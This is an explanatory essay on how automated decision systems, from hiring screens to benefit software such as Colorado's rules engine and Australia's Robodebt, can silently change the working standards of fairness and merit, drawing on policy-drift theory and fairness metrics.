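# How automated decisions can change the meaning of fairness and merit without anyone deciding to

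## What a norm says and how it is applied

Public bodies, banks and employers increasingly use software to make or prepare decisions about people. A program may sort job applications, estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, or pick out benefit claims for an official to check. The rules for such decisions are mostly older than the software. They require officials to treat people fairly, for example, or public employers to appoint on merit. These terms are broad, so they leave a lot to whoever applies them. When a program takes over part of that work, the standard applied to people in practice could change without anyone in authority deciding that it should, even though the written rule stays the same. Law, philosophy and computer science all bear on whether this happens to norms like fairness and merit, and whether it would matter, and each uses terms that need explaining first.

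### Three layers of a norm

A norm is a shared standard for how people should act or be treated, whether or not it is written into law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, usually upheld by social sanctions.

When a public body applies a norm, it helps to distinguish the official wording, the working standard and what the public believes is fair. The official wording is the text of the statute, regulation or manual. The working standard is the one that actual decisions follow, even if it differs from the text. Finding it requires looking at the decisions themselves, for example at who got a job and who didn't. What the public believes is fair may match either of the other two or neither.

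Any of these can change while the others stay the same. A parliament can rewrite a law while offices carry on as before. The working standard can also drift while the text stays fixed, and this happened long before computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of public workers who deal with citizens directly, Lipsky argued that overburdened staff handle their cases with routines and simplified pictures of their clients, and that these small decisions can add up to a policy its makers never intended. Lawyers have long described this gap as the difference between law in books and law in action. A gap between text and practice is therefore not, by itself, evidence that software has done anything new.

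Beliefs about which inequalities are fair vary widely between countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. In one task, according to AlphaGalileo's press notice on the study, *Luck or merit?*, participants decided whether real workers on an online platform should get a bonus for performance or by lottery. The meritocratic view, that unequal rewards are fair if they come from performance and unfair if they come from luck, was most common in the West. Many people elsewhere accepted both kinds of inequality (the libertarian view) or rejected both (the egalitarian view), and acceptance of inequality due to luck was high in China and India. The study shows that the same legal phrase would reach publics with quite different beliefs about fairness, but it compares places rather than periods, so it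 doesn't measure how fast those beliefs change.

People also hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. According to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow depending on what they expect others to do and what they think others expect of them. People can misperceive a norm. For example, many people in a town may privately find a practice unfair while each supposes that everyone else is fine with it.

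### What "fairness" leaves open

*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, presents the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's analysis of fairness, which has two parts: a constant precept, to treat like cases alike, and a varying criterion for which cases count as alike. People agree on the precept but argue about the criterion, which is partly why hardly anyone opposes fairness.

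On a procedural reading, a decision is fair if the decision-maker fixed the rules beforehand and applied them to everyone without favouritism. The chapter gives the example of a system that automatically fines every speeding driver the same amount, with no exception for a politician or for someone rushing to the hospital to see a sick relative. On a substantive reading, fairness depends on what the decisions do to people. A hiring rule that is procedurally fair can still be substantively unfair, for instance if it keeps out a group that already has fewer chances.

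Some complaints involve no comparison between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes this point from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that what is due to a person sometimes depends on how others fare and sometimes doesn't. A rejected applicant may object that the assessment of her was inaccurate, or that nobody could explain it, and telling her that everyone else got the same treatment doesn't answer either objection.

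Software is very consistent, so on the procedural reading of fairness it has an advantage over people, who get tired. But *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* warns that data analysis can turn up a correlation to justify almost any distinction, so a test that requires only consistency and a reason is too easy to pass. Computer scientists have written several of the competing readings as statistical tests, called fairness metrics, but someone still has to choose among them.

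### What "merit" leaves open

Public service laws and guidance define merit in different ways. Under the Government of Canada's *Public Service Employment Act* (2003), an appointment is based on merit when the person meets the essential qualifications for the work and the Public Service Commission has considered certain other needs of the organisation. The Commission need not consider more than one candidate, so a manager may lawfully appoint a qualified person without finding out whether a better one was available. Under the Australian Public Service Commission's *Guide on merit in the Australian Public Service* (2026), selection panels are to compare applicants with one another at every stage, not only with a benchmark.

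The laws also differ on what counts as merit. In California, according to CalHR's *Merit System Principles*, merit means only the ability to do the job, and ethnicity and gender may play no part. South Africa's *Public Service Act* (1994), as published by Acts Online, has selectors weigh skills and competence together with the need to redress the imbalances of the past. In New Zealand, a single 2020 Act leaves room for two different descriptions of merit in appointments. The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Merit based appointments* deliberately leaves the precise definition open and allows for team fit and community connections. In the Commission's *Making merit-based employment decisions*, the skills, experience and thinking that each role requires should define merit.

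The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) opens with David Miller and Amartya Sen both complaining that the idea is unclear. One dispute in the entry, over whether merit is a quality of the person or whatever makes someone produce more in the job, matters a great deal for prediction. The entry gives the example of a widget factory where Daryl is more skilled than John, faster, more careful and easier to work with. But the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets per hour than John. On the first view, Daryl has more merit, and output is only evidence of it, and misleading evidence in this case. On the second, John has more. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once defended something close to the second view and later took it back. The entry sides with the first view, on which an employer might have reasons to hire John, but greater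 merit isn't one of them. A model that accurately predicted widgets per hour would rank John above Daryl.

Brouwer (2025), in *Meritocracy*, describes another reading of merit, on which it is whatever an institution's own rules reward. On this reading, a bank's chief executive who meets the bonus conditions in her contract merits the bonus, even if she loaded the bank with too much debt. This is awkward for anyone worried about change, because a new criterion would redefine merit and so could never depart from it.

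Changes in the meaning of merit are not unusual. The word has been in Australian public service law since 1902, but according to the Australian Public Service Commission, the 1922 Act applied it selectively, favouring returning soldiers and restricting others by gender, marital status, age and background. Most of the restrictions had gone by the mid-1980s. In this case, though, lawmakers had put the restrictions in a statute, where anyone could read them and campaign against them.

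### How a predictive model reaches a decision

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three forms of automation. In the first, programmers write existing rules into code, as when an agency's software checks benefit claims against the eligibility conditions. In the second, developers use machine learning to imitate past human judgments, such as the marks teachers gave essays. In the third, a computer searches past data for patterns that predict some outcome, and the organisation acts on the predictions.

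Suppose a bank takes the predictive route because it wants to lend to creditworthy people. Its training data are records of past borrowers, showing what the bank knew when each of them applied and how the loan turned out. These records don't include creditworthiness itself, so the developers pick a target variable, the outcome that the model will learn to predict. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), creditworthiness becomes the probability of missing a payment. Missed payments are a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that nobody can measure directly.

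The model gives each new applicant a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of the target outcome. A threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. If *p(x)* is the estimated probability that an applicant with record *x* will miss a payment, and *t* is the threshold, the bank lends when *p(x)* is below *t* and refuses otherwise. A score of 0.7 describes people with similar records, and it is accurate if seven in ten of them would miss a payment were the bank to lend to them all. A bank that refuses everyone with that score also refuses the three in ten who would pay on time.

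The threshold mostly determines how many people are selected, while the target variable and the training data determine how they are ranked, which gives a broad word like "good" a specific meaning. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but finds that hard to measure and uses sales figures instead. The search for good employees becomes a search for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites a real health care case from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). The tool Optum ImpactPro was meant to identify health needs, but its target variable was health costs, which can be low for people who have great needs but poor access to care.

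Ordinary testing may miss a poor proxy. Developers usually test a model on past cases with the same kind of label as the training data. If arrests stand in for crime, and police arrest some groups more readily than others, the test measures how well the model predicts arrests rather than crime. Passi and Barocas point out that when both sets of data contain the same error, the results can't show where the model goes wrong. Building a model does, however, require developers to commit to some definition of what they want to predict. An employer who relies on interviewers' judgment may never have written down what "good" means.

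### Recommender systems and language models

A recommender system also predicts, but it ranks posts, videos or products for each user instead of ruling on an application, so there is no rejected candidate who could appeal. It typically ranks items by the estimated chance that the user will click, watch or buy, and it does so again every time the user comes back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes algorithms that help to allocate benefits and burdens from those that provide information, though the distinction isn't always clear. It cites Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who studied an advertisement for careers in science and engineering. Nobody had refused women a job, but fewer women than men saw the advertisement, although its design was gender-neutral. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that other advertisers had bid more for women's attention.

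A language model in the role of adviser is different again. Its developers train it to continue text, and then train it further towards answers that human raters or automatic checks favour. A manager who asks it which of two applicants is stronger gets a paragraph of reasons. No one has chosen a target variable for merit in that exchange, and there may be no score or threshold to inspect. Whatever standard the answer follows comes from the training and from how the manager put the question. (An employer can also have a language model grade every application from 1 to 10 and cut off the list at 7, in which case it works as a screening tool and the earlier vocabulary applies.)

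### A city that appoints on merit

In an invented city, the law on municipal jobs has one sentence about selection, which requires appointment on merit. In year 1, personnel officers read every application and draw up the shortlists. They shortlist 46% of all applicants and 40% of those with a career break, meaning a long gap in paid work to raise children, care for a relative or recover from an illness.

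The city then brings in a screening model. The supplier trains it on past employees' records to predict supervisors' performance ratings, and the department sets the threshold so that about as many applicants get through as before. The department tells applicants about the tool, as Australian agencies should now do under the Australian guide. By year 4, the department shortlists 46.5% of all applicants and 24% of those with career breaks.

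Nobody amended the law, the council did not vote on career breaks, and no one in the department asked the supplier to count them against anyone. A yearly report that gave only the overall rate would show almost no change, because a small group can lose a lot while everyone else gains a little.

The official wording has not changed. The working standard seems to have changed, but the two percentages don't prove it. Perhaps the people with career breaks who applied in year 4 were less qualified for the jobs on offer. Or perhaps the officers in year 1 made allowances that the law never required, and the model's selections are closer to merit than theirs were. Whether they are closer depends on whether supervisors' ratings measure merit, and on which reading of merit the city's lawmakers had in mind, if they had one. A woman who isn't shortlisted after four years of caring for her father could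 say that nobody looked at what she can do. The department could reply that it ran every application through the same model with the same threshold. Hardly anyone in the city has seen the 24% figure, and residents may go on believing that merit means what it meant in year 1. Or they may hear enough stories from friends to start taking it for granted that a career break counts against you.

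## Change in a norm without a decision to change it

Since the early 2000s, political scientists have studied how a law or institution can change greatly while its text stays the same. Their cases are mostly American social programmes and involve no software, but they help separate two questions that are easy to confuse when a city starts using a screening model: whether the rule or the world around it changed, and whether anyone intended the change.

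### Drift, conversion, layering and displacement

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that American welfare programmes came to protect people against fewer of the risks they faced during the 1980s and 1990s, even though Congress kept most of the programmes. The standard view at the time was that the welfare state had survived more or less intact. But between 1979 and 1998, for example, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%, and public coverage made up little of the loss. Hacker called this policy drift, a change in a policy's effects that happens because circumstances change while the rules stay the same.

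The simplest case is a sum of money that nobody adjusts for inflation. In 1934 the National Firearms Act put a $200 tax on weapons such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. According to *Litigating Policy Drift* (Hackett, 2023), that was more than $4,000 in 2023 money, enough to keep most people from owning one. In 2023 the tax was still $200, worth about 5% of its original value, and it no longer deterred many buyers.

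Conversion means using an existing rule for a new purpose without rewriting it. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations later convinced federal courts that union organising was in restraint of trade too, and used the Act against unions.

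Layering adds new rules next to the old ones. Critics of the American welfare state could not abolish the popular public pension, Social Security, so when they had the votes they created and expanded tax breaks for private retirement accounts that compete with it. Displacement replaces the old rules. It can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, but *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes a slow version, in which market institutions in China and Cuba compete with state-run ones and gain ground as more people switch to them.

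Drift and conversion matter most for a norm that keeps its wording, because they leave the text unchanged. Layering and displacement introduce new rules, which people can find and read.

Whether a rule is more likely to undergo conversion or drift depends partly on how much discretion it leaves to the people who apply it, though scholars disagree about how. In Hacker's scheme, conversion is likely when the rule is vague, and drift when the rule is precise and formal change is difficult. Mahoney and Thelen instead associate drift with rules that leave a lot of discretion. Hacker's version fits the firearms tax better, since a figure of $200 leaves nothing to interpret. It also suggests that merit might be open to conversion while officials apply the word themselves, but to drift once a supplier has turned it into a fixed model, because the working standard is then about as precise as a tax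 rate.

### A definition

A silent norm change is a change in the working standard, or in what people accept as fair, that no authorised body decided on and few people noticed.

The working standard for shortlisting has changed when a model's decisions differ from those the personnel officers would have made on a whole kind of file that someone could describe, such as those with a career break. If the model rejects a single file that the officers would have shortlisted, that isn't a new standard, because two officers can disagree about a borderline case. The comparison is between decisions on the same file, so a change in who applies doesn't count.

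An authorised body is one with the legal power to settle the standard, and it has decided on a change only if it considered that change. A council that approves a software contract has decided to buy a tool, but it hasn't decided anything about career breaks unless it considered them. If the purchase counted as a decision on everything that followed from it, a legislature would have decided on every consequence of every law it passes, and the word "decided" would no longer distinguish the changes a body considered from those it didn't.

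No parliament can settle what people believe about fairness, so these beliefs nearly always change without anyone deciding to change them. The question for beliefs is whether people noticed that their views had shifted. Mahoney and Thelen point out that institutions rest on shared understandings that are often only implicit, and that when these shift, an institution can change in practice while its formal rules stay the same.

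"Few people noticed" is a matter of degree, and it can stop being true. A change may go unnoticed for years and then become a public scandal. (How to measure a slow change is a separate problem, for later.)

The definition leaves out intention, and political scientists disagree about its role in drift. In 2004 Hacker accepted that drift could be wholly inadvertent, although much of it came from people blocking attempts to update a policy. By 2015 Hacker and colleagues were defining drift as occurring when institutions or policies are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* objects that drift can occur without any blocked attempt to reverse it. It considers first whether anyone recognises the drift, then whether policymakers try to correct it, and only then how they respond. This seems the better approach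 because it doesn't require proof of a motive to establish that something changed.

Conversion raises the same difficulty. Mahoney and Thelen describe it as the strategic work of people who exploit an ambiguity. Yet *Gradual institutional change* (2013), a blog post on their theory, quotes them saying that outcomes "need not reflect the goals of any particular group". Silent norm change includes shifts that nobody engineered, unless everybody saw them.

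### Frozen amounts, frozen categories and the courts

Hackett distinguishes two kinds of rigid rule that produce drift. Interval freezing fixes a number, like the $200 tax, and categorical freezing fixes the boundaries of a category of people or activities. For example, many American states passed laws in the nineteenth century that took the vote away from people convicted of felonies. The category stayed the same, but the prison population grew greatly, and the number of people who had lost the vote rose from 1.17 million in 1976 to 6.1 million in 2016. More than a third of them were African American. Hackett argues that such a category changes in meaning because its boundaries stay fixed.

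Drift can reverse a rule's purpose. In 1864 Congress capped lawyers' fees in veterans' benefit claims at $10 to protect Civil War veterans from greedy lawyers. As the dollar lost value, the cap began to prevent veterans from hiring a lawyer at all. Liberals object to drift when inflation erodes benefits, and conservatives object when civil rights measures outlast what they see as the conditions they were written for. Hackett holds that there is no neutral standard for when to update a rule, and that people will disagree about whether a rule is outdated or stable.

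Courts find drift hard to remedy. Judges are reluctant to rewrite legislation, especially where the text is clear, and they value clear-cut rules whose effects people can predict. A plaintiff must show a real injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would remedy it, which is difficult when the rule is decades old and the harm built up slowly. Some people don't know which rule affected them. Federal laws from the 1970s let religious hospitals refuse to perform abortions and sterilisations, and Catholic hospital systems have since grown through mergers. In a survey that Hackett cites, more than a third of women whose main hospital for reproductive care was Catholic didn't know it was.

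Lawmakers can also deny responsibility. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld strict limits on federal funding for abortions, reasoning that the government need not remove obstacles it hadn't created, such as poverty.

Courts do sometimes act, but late. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that a state could collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence there. As online shopping grew, the rule cost the states a lot of revenue, and the Court dropped it in 2018. Most states with a sales tax replaced it with fixed thresholds, typically $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions in the state. As online trade kept growing, these thresholds began to burden small businesses.

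An applicant who suspected that a screening model had marked her down for a career break would probably have similar trouble. She would need to know that the shortlisting rate had fallen and show that the model had caused the fall. The city could reply that it had never adopted a rule about career breaks.

### How people respond to drift

Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, studied how drift affects later politics. They followed American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance from the mid-twentieth century on. Because the old rule stays in force, the people who lose from drift have to work around that rule, often by going to the states or the courts. Organisations that grew up around the rule adapt or collapse, and new ones form to represent people it serves badly.

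Labour law is a good example of this pattern. Congress passed the Wagner Act, the main law on private-sector unions, in 1935 and last revised it in 1959. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1940s, compared with 6.4% in 2018. The Act prevents states from writing their own union rules for most of these workers, so campaigners turned to state employment laws, which set minimum standards and give rights to individuals. New organisations campaigned for domestic workers, day labourers and others whom the Act excludes or the unions had found hard to organise. But individual rights didn't restore collective bargaining power, and some of the new groups competed with the unions for money.

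Drift created pressure that helped bring about major legislation on health care in 2010 and welfare in 1996. Disability insurance drifted towards more generous coverage, from 0.18% of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016, though Galvin and Hacker note that officials also contributed by reading the eligibility rules more broadly.

They chose large, well-studied cases, so we can't tell from their work how often drift gets no response. They also find that voters seldom start the pushback, which usually comes from politicians and organised groups. People rejected by a screening model have no organisation, and most don't know about each other. I expect the response to be weaker in their case, or at least slower.

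### A moving standard and a frozen one

Automation can keep a standard fixed while society changes, or change the standard while society stays the same. Suppose the applicants, the jobs and the residents' idea of merit in the invented city were the same in year 4 as in year 1. The model still shortlisted far fewer people with career breaks than the officers had, so the standard had changed. This second kind of change is close to conversion, except that nobody has to have wanted it.

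Suppose instead that the model had copied the officers' year-1 decisions perfectly, and that the city never retrained it. On its first day nothing changes. Over the next ten years, many more people take time off to look after their parents, and employers stop treating a gap in employment as a sign of unreliability. The officers would probably have changed their minds as well, if they had still been reading the files. But as with the $200 tax, the standard stays the same while society changes, and the model still deducts as many points for a gap as it did in year 1.

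This can count as a norm change even though the frozen model gives every file the same decision as before, so *f* hasn't changed. A standard can be described by the features it uses or by what those features stand for, and the city's law requires merit without mentioning gaps in a record. If a gap was once a rough sign that someone's skills were out of date, and has since become a sign of very little, the same deduction no longer reflects the same thing. This applies Hackett's point about categories to a model.

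The objection does show that whether the norm has changed depends on the baseline. The frozen model has changed nothing relative to the decisions of year 1. The change appears only in a comparison with what the officers would decide today, which is harder to establish, particularly if they have left.

People can freeze a standard without any software. Galvin and Hacker, drawing on work by Chloe Thurston, recount that as late as the 1970s American mortgage lenders treated women as worse credit risks than men, on the grounds that pregnancy and childcare would interrupt their income. By then many more women had paid jobs, and there was growing evidence that they were the better risk. Women's organisations lobbied, sued and pressed regulators, and in 1974 Congress banned sex discrimination in lending.

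Retraining the model on recent data can update a standard that has stayed fixed, but each new version may move the standard, again without a vote. A city therefore can't avoid both an outdated standard and an unapproved change just by choosing how often to retrain.

### Bias, errors and open decisions

A standard can be biased against a group without having changed. If the officers had already been shortlisting only 24% of applicants with career breaks, and the model did the same, those applicants might have a good complaint about bias, but the standard would be the same as before. A standard could also change without affecting the success rate of any group the city monitors, for example if a model started to prefer long service with one employer over varied experience.

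A software error is a departure from what the developers intended. If the program misread dates and took a two-month gap for two years, everyone would agree on how to fix it once somebody found the error. A norm can change silently even when the software works as specified, with no error to find. The two can overlap, because an error that runs for years changes the working standard during that time.

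Loss of accuracy is different again. A model loses accuracy when it becomes worse at predicting its target variable. Engineers often call this "model drift", which can be confusing. A frozen model will often lose accuracy as well. But the city's model could keep predicting supervisors' ratings accurately while the ratings became a worse measure of merit.

Open repeal is the easy case. South Dakota abolished its 200-transaction threshold in 2023, and anyone who cared could find out.

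Court rulings are less simple because they can transform a standard without changing the text. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment opportunity. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on Robert Lieberman, describe how officials and civil rights groups then took cases to the courts, whose broad readings produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. The working standard changed greatly, but judges have the authority to interpret a statute, and they give their reasons in public, where the losing side can challenge them. The use of the Sherman Act against unions was conversion, but for the same reason it wasn't silent.

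### Three hard cases

Whether an update changes the standard depends on whose outcomes it alters, not only on how many. Suppose the supplier sends the city an update that alters 2% of outcomes. With 10,000 applicants, that is 200 decisions, say 100 people who lose a place on the shortlist and 100 who gain one. If they have nothing in common except scores close to the threshold, the standard hasn't changed. But suppose that 500 of the applicants have career breaks, and that 200 of them were on the shortlist before the update. If 80 of the 100 people who lose a place are from this group and none of those who gain one are, 120 remain on the shortlist. The group's rate falls from 40% to 24%, while the overall rate stays the same.

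A published change that nobody reads is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether a body with authority over the norm decided to make it. If the city's personnel board has the power to define merit, debates career breaks, and announces the result on page 60 of a technical notice, this isn't a silent norm change, though residents may resent how obscurely it was announced. If the same sentence appears in the supplier's release notes and no board ever discusses it, the change is still silent, because a supplier has no authority to define merit.

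A change can be partly decided and partly not. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a clause, almost unnoticed at the time, that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Hacker describes how companies rushed to set up such plans and the clause increasingly thwarted states' efforts to extend coverage. Congress enacted the clause, but it's much less clear that it decided on these effects.

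An official might also notice the change and say nothing. If the head of personnel sees the 24% figure in year 3 and tells no one, but has no power over the standard, the change is still silent, because one person's knowledge isn't a decision by an authorised body. If she does have that power and keeps the model because she likes the result, the city has a concealed policy from that day, and only the period before it counts as silent norm change. This distinction doesn't settle whether she did wrong.

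It may be impossible to tell which of these happened. Galvin and Hacker note that blocking an update is harder to trace to anyone than passing a new law, which is partly why it appeals to people with unpopular aims. An official who never read the report also leaves much the same paper trail as one who read it and said nothing.

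## How a rule changes when it is turned into software

The people who turn a phrase like "appointment on merit" into something a computer can calculate are mostly programmers and suppliers. They have to answer questions the law left open, and may not realise they are doing so.

### From a legal phrase to a program

In the invented city, the law doesn't specify whose opinion of an employee counts. The supplier settled that when it made supervisors' ratings the target variable, so a clerk's patience with the public now counts only if a supervisor sees it.

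The supplier then chose the inputs. The application form asks for employment dates, so the model uses them. It doesn't use the covering letter, where an applicant might explain that she spent a gap in employment managing her father's care and finances. An officer could give that explanation a lot of weight or none, but leaving out the letter means it can't count for any applicant.

The choice of threshold implies a judgment about whether it is worse to turn away a strong candidate or to interview a weak one, and the law doesn't cover that question either. The department kept the shortlist at about its old length, so the number of interviews it was used to holding in effect determined the answer.

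The default for missing data is the easiest choice to overlook. Suppose one input is the applicant's latest performance rating, from 1 to 5, and a woman who has been out of paid work for four years has none. If the programmer fills the blank with 0, she ranks below the worst-rated employee in the city. If he uses the average, say 3.4, the blank does her little harm. He could also have the program send applications without a rating to an officer, which takes staff time. Nothing in the merit law helps him choose, and he may end up with 0 only because the database fills empty fields that way.

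The officers also had to handle blanks and borderline cases, but each officer handled only their own files and could treat the next one differently. A programmer's choice applies to every file until somebody changes the code.

### Colorado's benefit rules

Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, found many problems even where the law already consists of detailed rules and the software has nothing to predict. Citron, an American law professor, studied the systems that states use to decide on benefits such as food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Programmers write the policy into tables of conditions, and a separate program applies the tables to each claim.

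Citron argues that writing the tables often changes the policy. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, programmers seldom know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than decisions that weigh several factors. For example, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

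Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. State employees wrote the tables of rules, and a private contractor built the program that applied them. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no state or federal law authorised. Even after newspapers reported the problem, the state took two years to fix it. Another rule cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some mistakes favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave college students food stamps without the 20 hours of work a week that federal law required.

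Caseworkers reviewed and finalised these decisions, but their review didn't prevent the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Some staff recognised that the rules were faulty and entered fictitious data to get round them.

Citron calls Colorado a worst case and says milder distortions elsewhere would be more likely to stay hidden. That is plausible, though undetected errors can't be counted. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes the 900 rules differently, as rules that had never gone through notice and comment, the procedure in which an American agency publishes a proposed rule and the public responds. A rule that only skipped this procedure might fill a gap in the law, whereas an incorrect rule conflicts with the law and can be corrected to match it. Nearly all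 of Citron's examples from 2008 conflict with a statute or regulation.

Software can also influence a rule before anyone writes it. Citron cites a legal-aid worker in Massachusetts who reported that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. When fortnightly figures were missing, the software by default spread the annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and then claims benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to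 have hidden A$13,000.

The agency then asked her to explain the discrepancy, and if she couldn't, it demanded repayment. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* describes this as moving the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. The agency had used averaging before, but now a yearly average could be the only evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight. Parliament had not voted for either change. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, and collected about A$751 million of it.

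Robodebt involved intentional deception, however. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the earlier Royal Commission's findings that the social services department had advised that averaging was unlawful, but that the proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission itself found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in that department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, in 2017.

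Ministers therefore approved the scheme without a paper that explained its central assumption, although some officials knew well what the software would do. The case is good evidence that a default can reverse the burden of proof for hundreds of thousands of people, but not that such changes happen without anyone choosing them.

### Policy that comes with a purchase

Accidental change is more likely when an agency buys a system without asking how it works. Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that American agencies buy predictive systems much as they buy other goods. Procurement law promotes good prices and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. An agency usually has to give reasons and hear from the public when it makes policy, but not when it buys something.

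One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use in sentencing in Wisconsin, where courts may not treat gender as a sentencing factor. The state explained that men and women took the same assessment, but that COMPAS then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. If women generally score lower, a woman would rank higher among women than a man with the same answers would rank among men.

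This may amount to sentencing by gender, and the federal government's lawyer conceded to the Supreme Court that the use of gender raised a serious constitutional issue. But he advised the Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had deliberated about the use of gender, and concluded that the state left the choice to the vendor. This is closer to silent norm change than anything in Robodebt, because apparently nobody with authority over sentencing had considered the choice.

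In another of their cases, the Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores from taking food stamps in 2002 after its software flagged their sales as probable fraud. The software treated large purchases, purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars as suspicious. The stores served East African Muslim communities. A reporter found that women there often shopped in groups of two or three, that families without cars bought a lot in one trip, and that customers ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than by the pound. The rule against fraud had not changed, but in practice a shop could come under suspicion because its customers didn't shop like most other people. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that someone has to choose between building one model for everybody and several for different populations, and they regard this as a policy decision.

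Agencies often couldn't explain such choices. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and details of how it had been developed.

### Software that officials must use

In more recent cases, officials still make the decision but have to make it inside a program. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use for the first decision on a disability claim. The tool takes examiners through the five steps in the regulations, then generates the official explanation that judges read on appeal. If its screens make a permissible line of reasoning hard to reach, that reasoning won't appear in the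 explanation, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.

In one update to the tool, the agency blocked examiners from basing a decision on a rule in its guidelines. It changed how the rule works through the software's settings rather than by amending the regulation. The stated aim was to stop examiners from using the rule inadvertently, so the block may have prevented mistakes. Talbert, a data scientist writing an opinion piece, gives no figures for how many claims were decided differently as a result.

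Talbert's second example has clearer effects. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the options its software can recommend when assessing whether to detain someone. Talbert cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases, but the article doesn't name the study it came from. However, the agency removed the option on purpose, so if it had the legal power to do so, this was a policy adopted without public notice rather than a silent norm change.

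In Australia, software kept applying a rule after Parliament had changed it. Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" cut or cancel the benefits of job seekers who persistently broke the conditions without a reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may" so that officials could consider, for example, whether someone who missed a morning appointment had turned up that afternoon. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), nobody changed the software, and quality checks did not catch the problem. The program still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and 964 people lost their benefits this way before the department paused the cancellations in July 2024.

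Here the official wording changed but the standard applied in practice did not, the reverse of the city's case. Officials had gained discretion on paper, but the program gave them no opportunity to use it. Repairs have been slow. Shepparton News reports that the department's head told a Senate committee it would need an extended period to make the system lawful.

### A fairness metric as a definition of fairness

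Developers who want a model to be fair can choose from many metrics. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (Tolan, 2018), a review for the European Commission, mentions at least 21 definitions. Those that compare groups fall into three families. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Error rate balance requires it to be wrong equally often in each group. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in each group.

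Definitions of fairness can conflict, as a dispute about the COMPAS risk scores showed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 42% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company gave a reply that can be true alongside those figures. It said its scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at practically the same rate.

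A bank's model can produce the same conflict. Suppose it flags borrowers who are likely to default, in two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 50 | 20 |
| People the model flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection (share of defaulters the model flags) | 80% | 80% |
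| Share of reliable payers the model flags | 20% | 5% |

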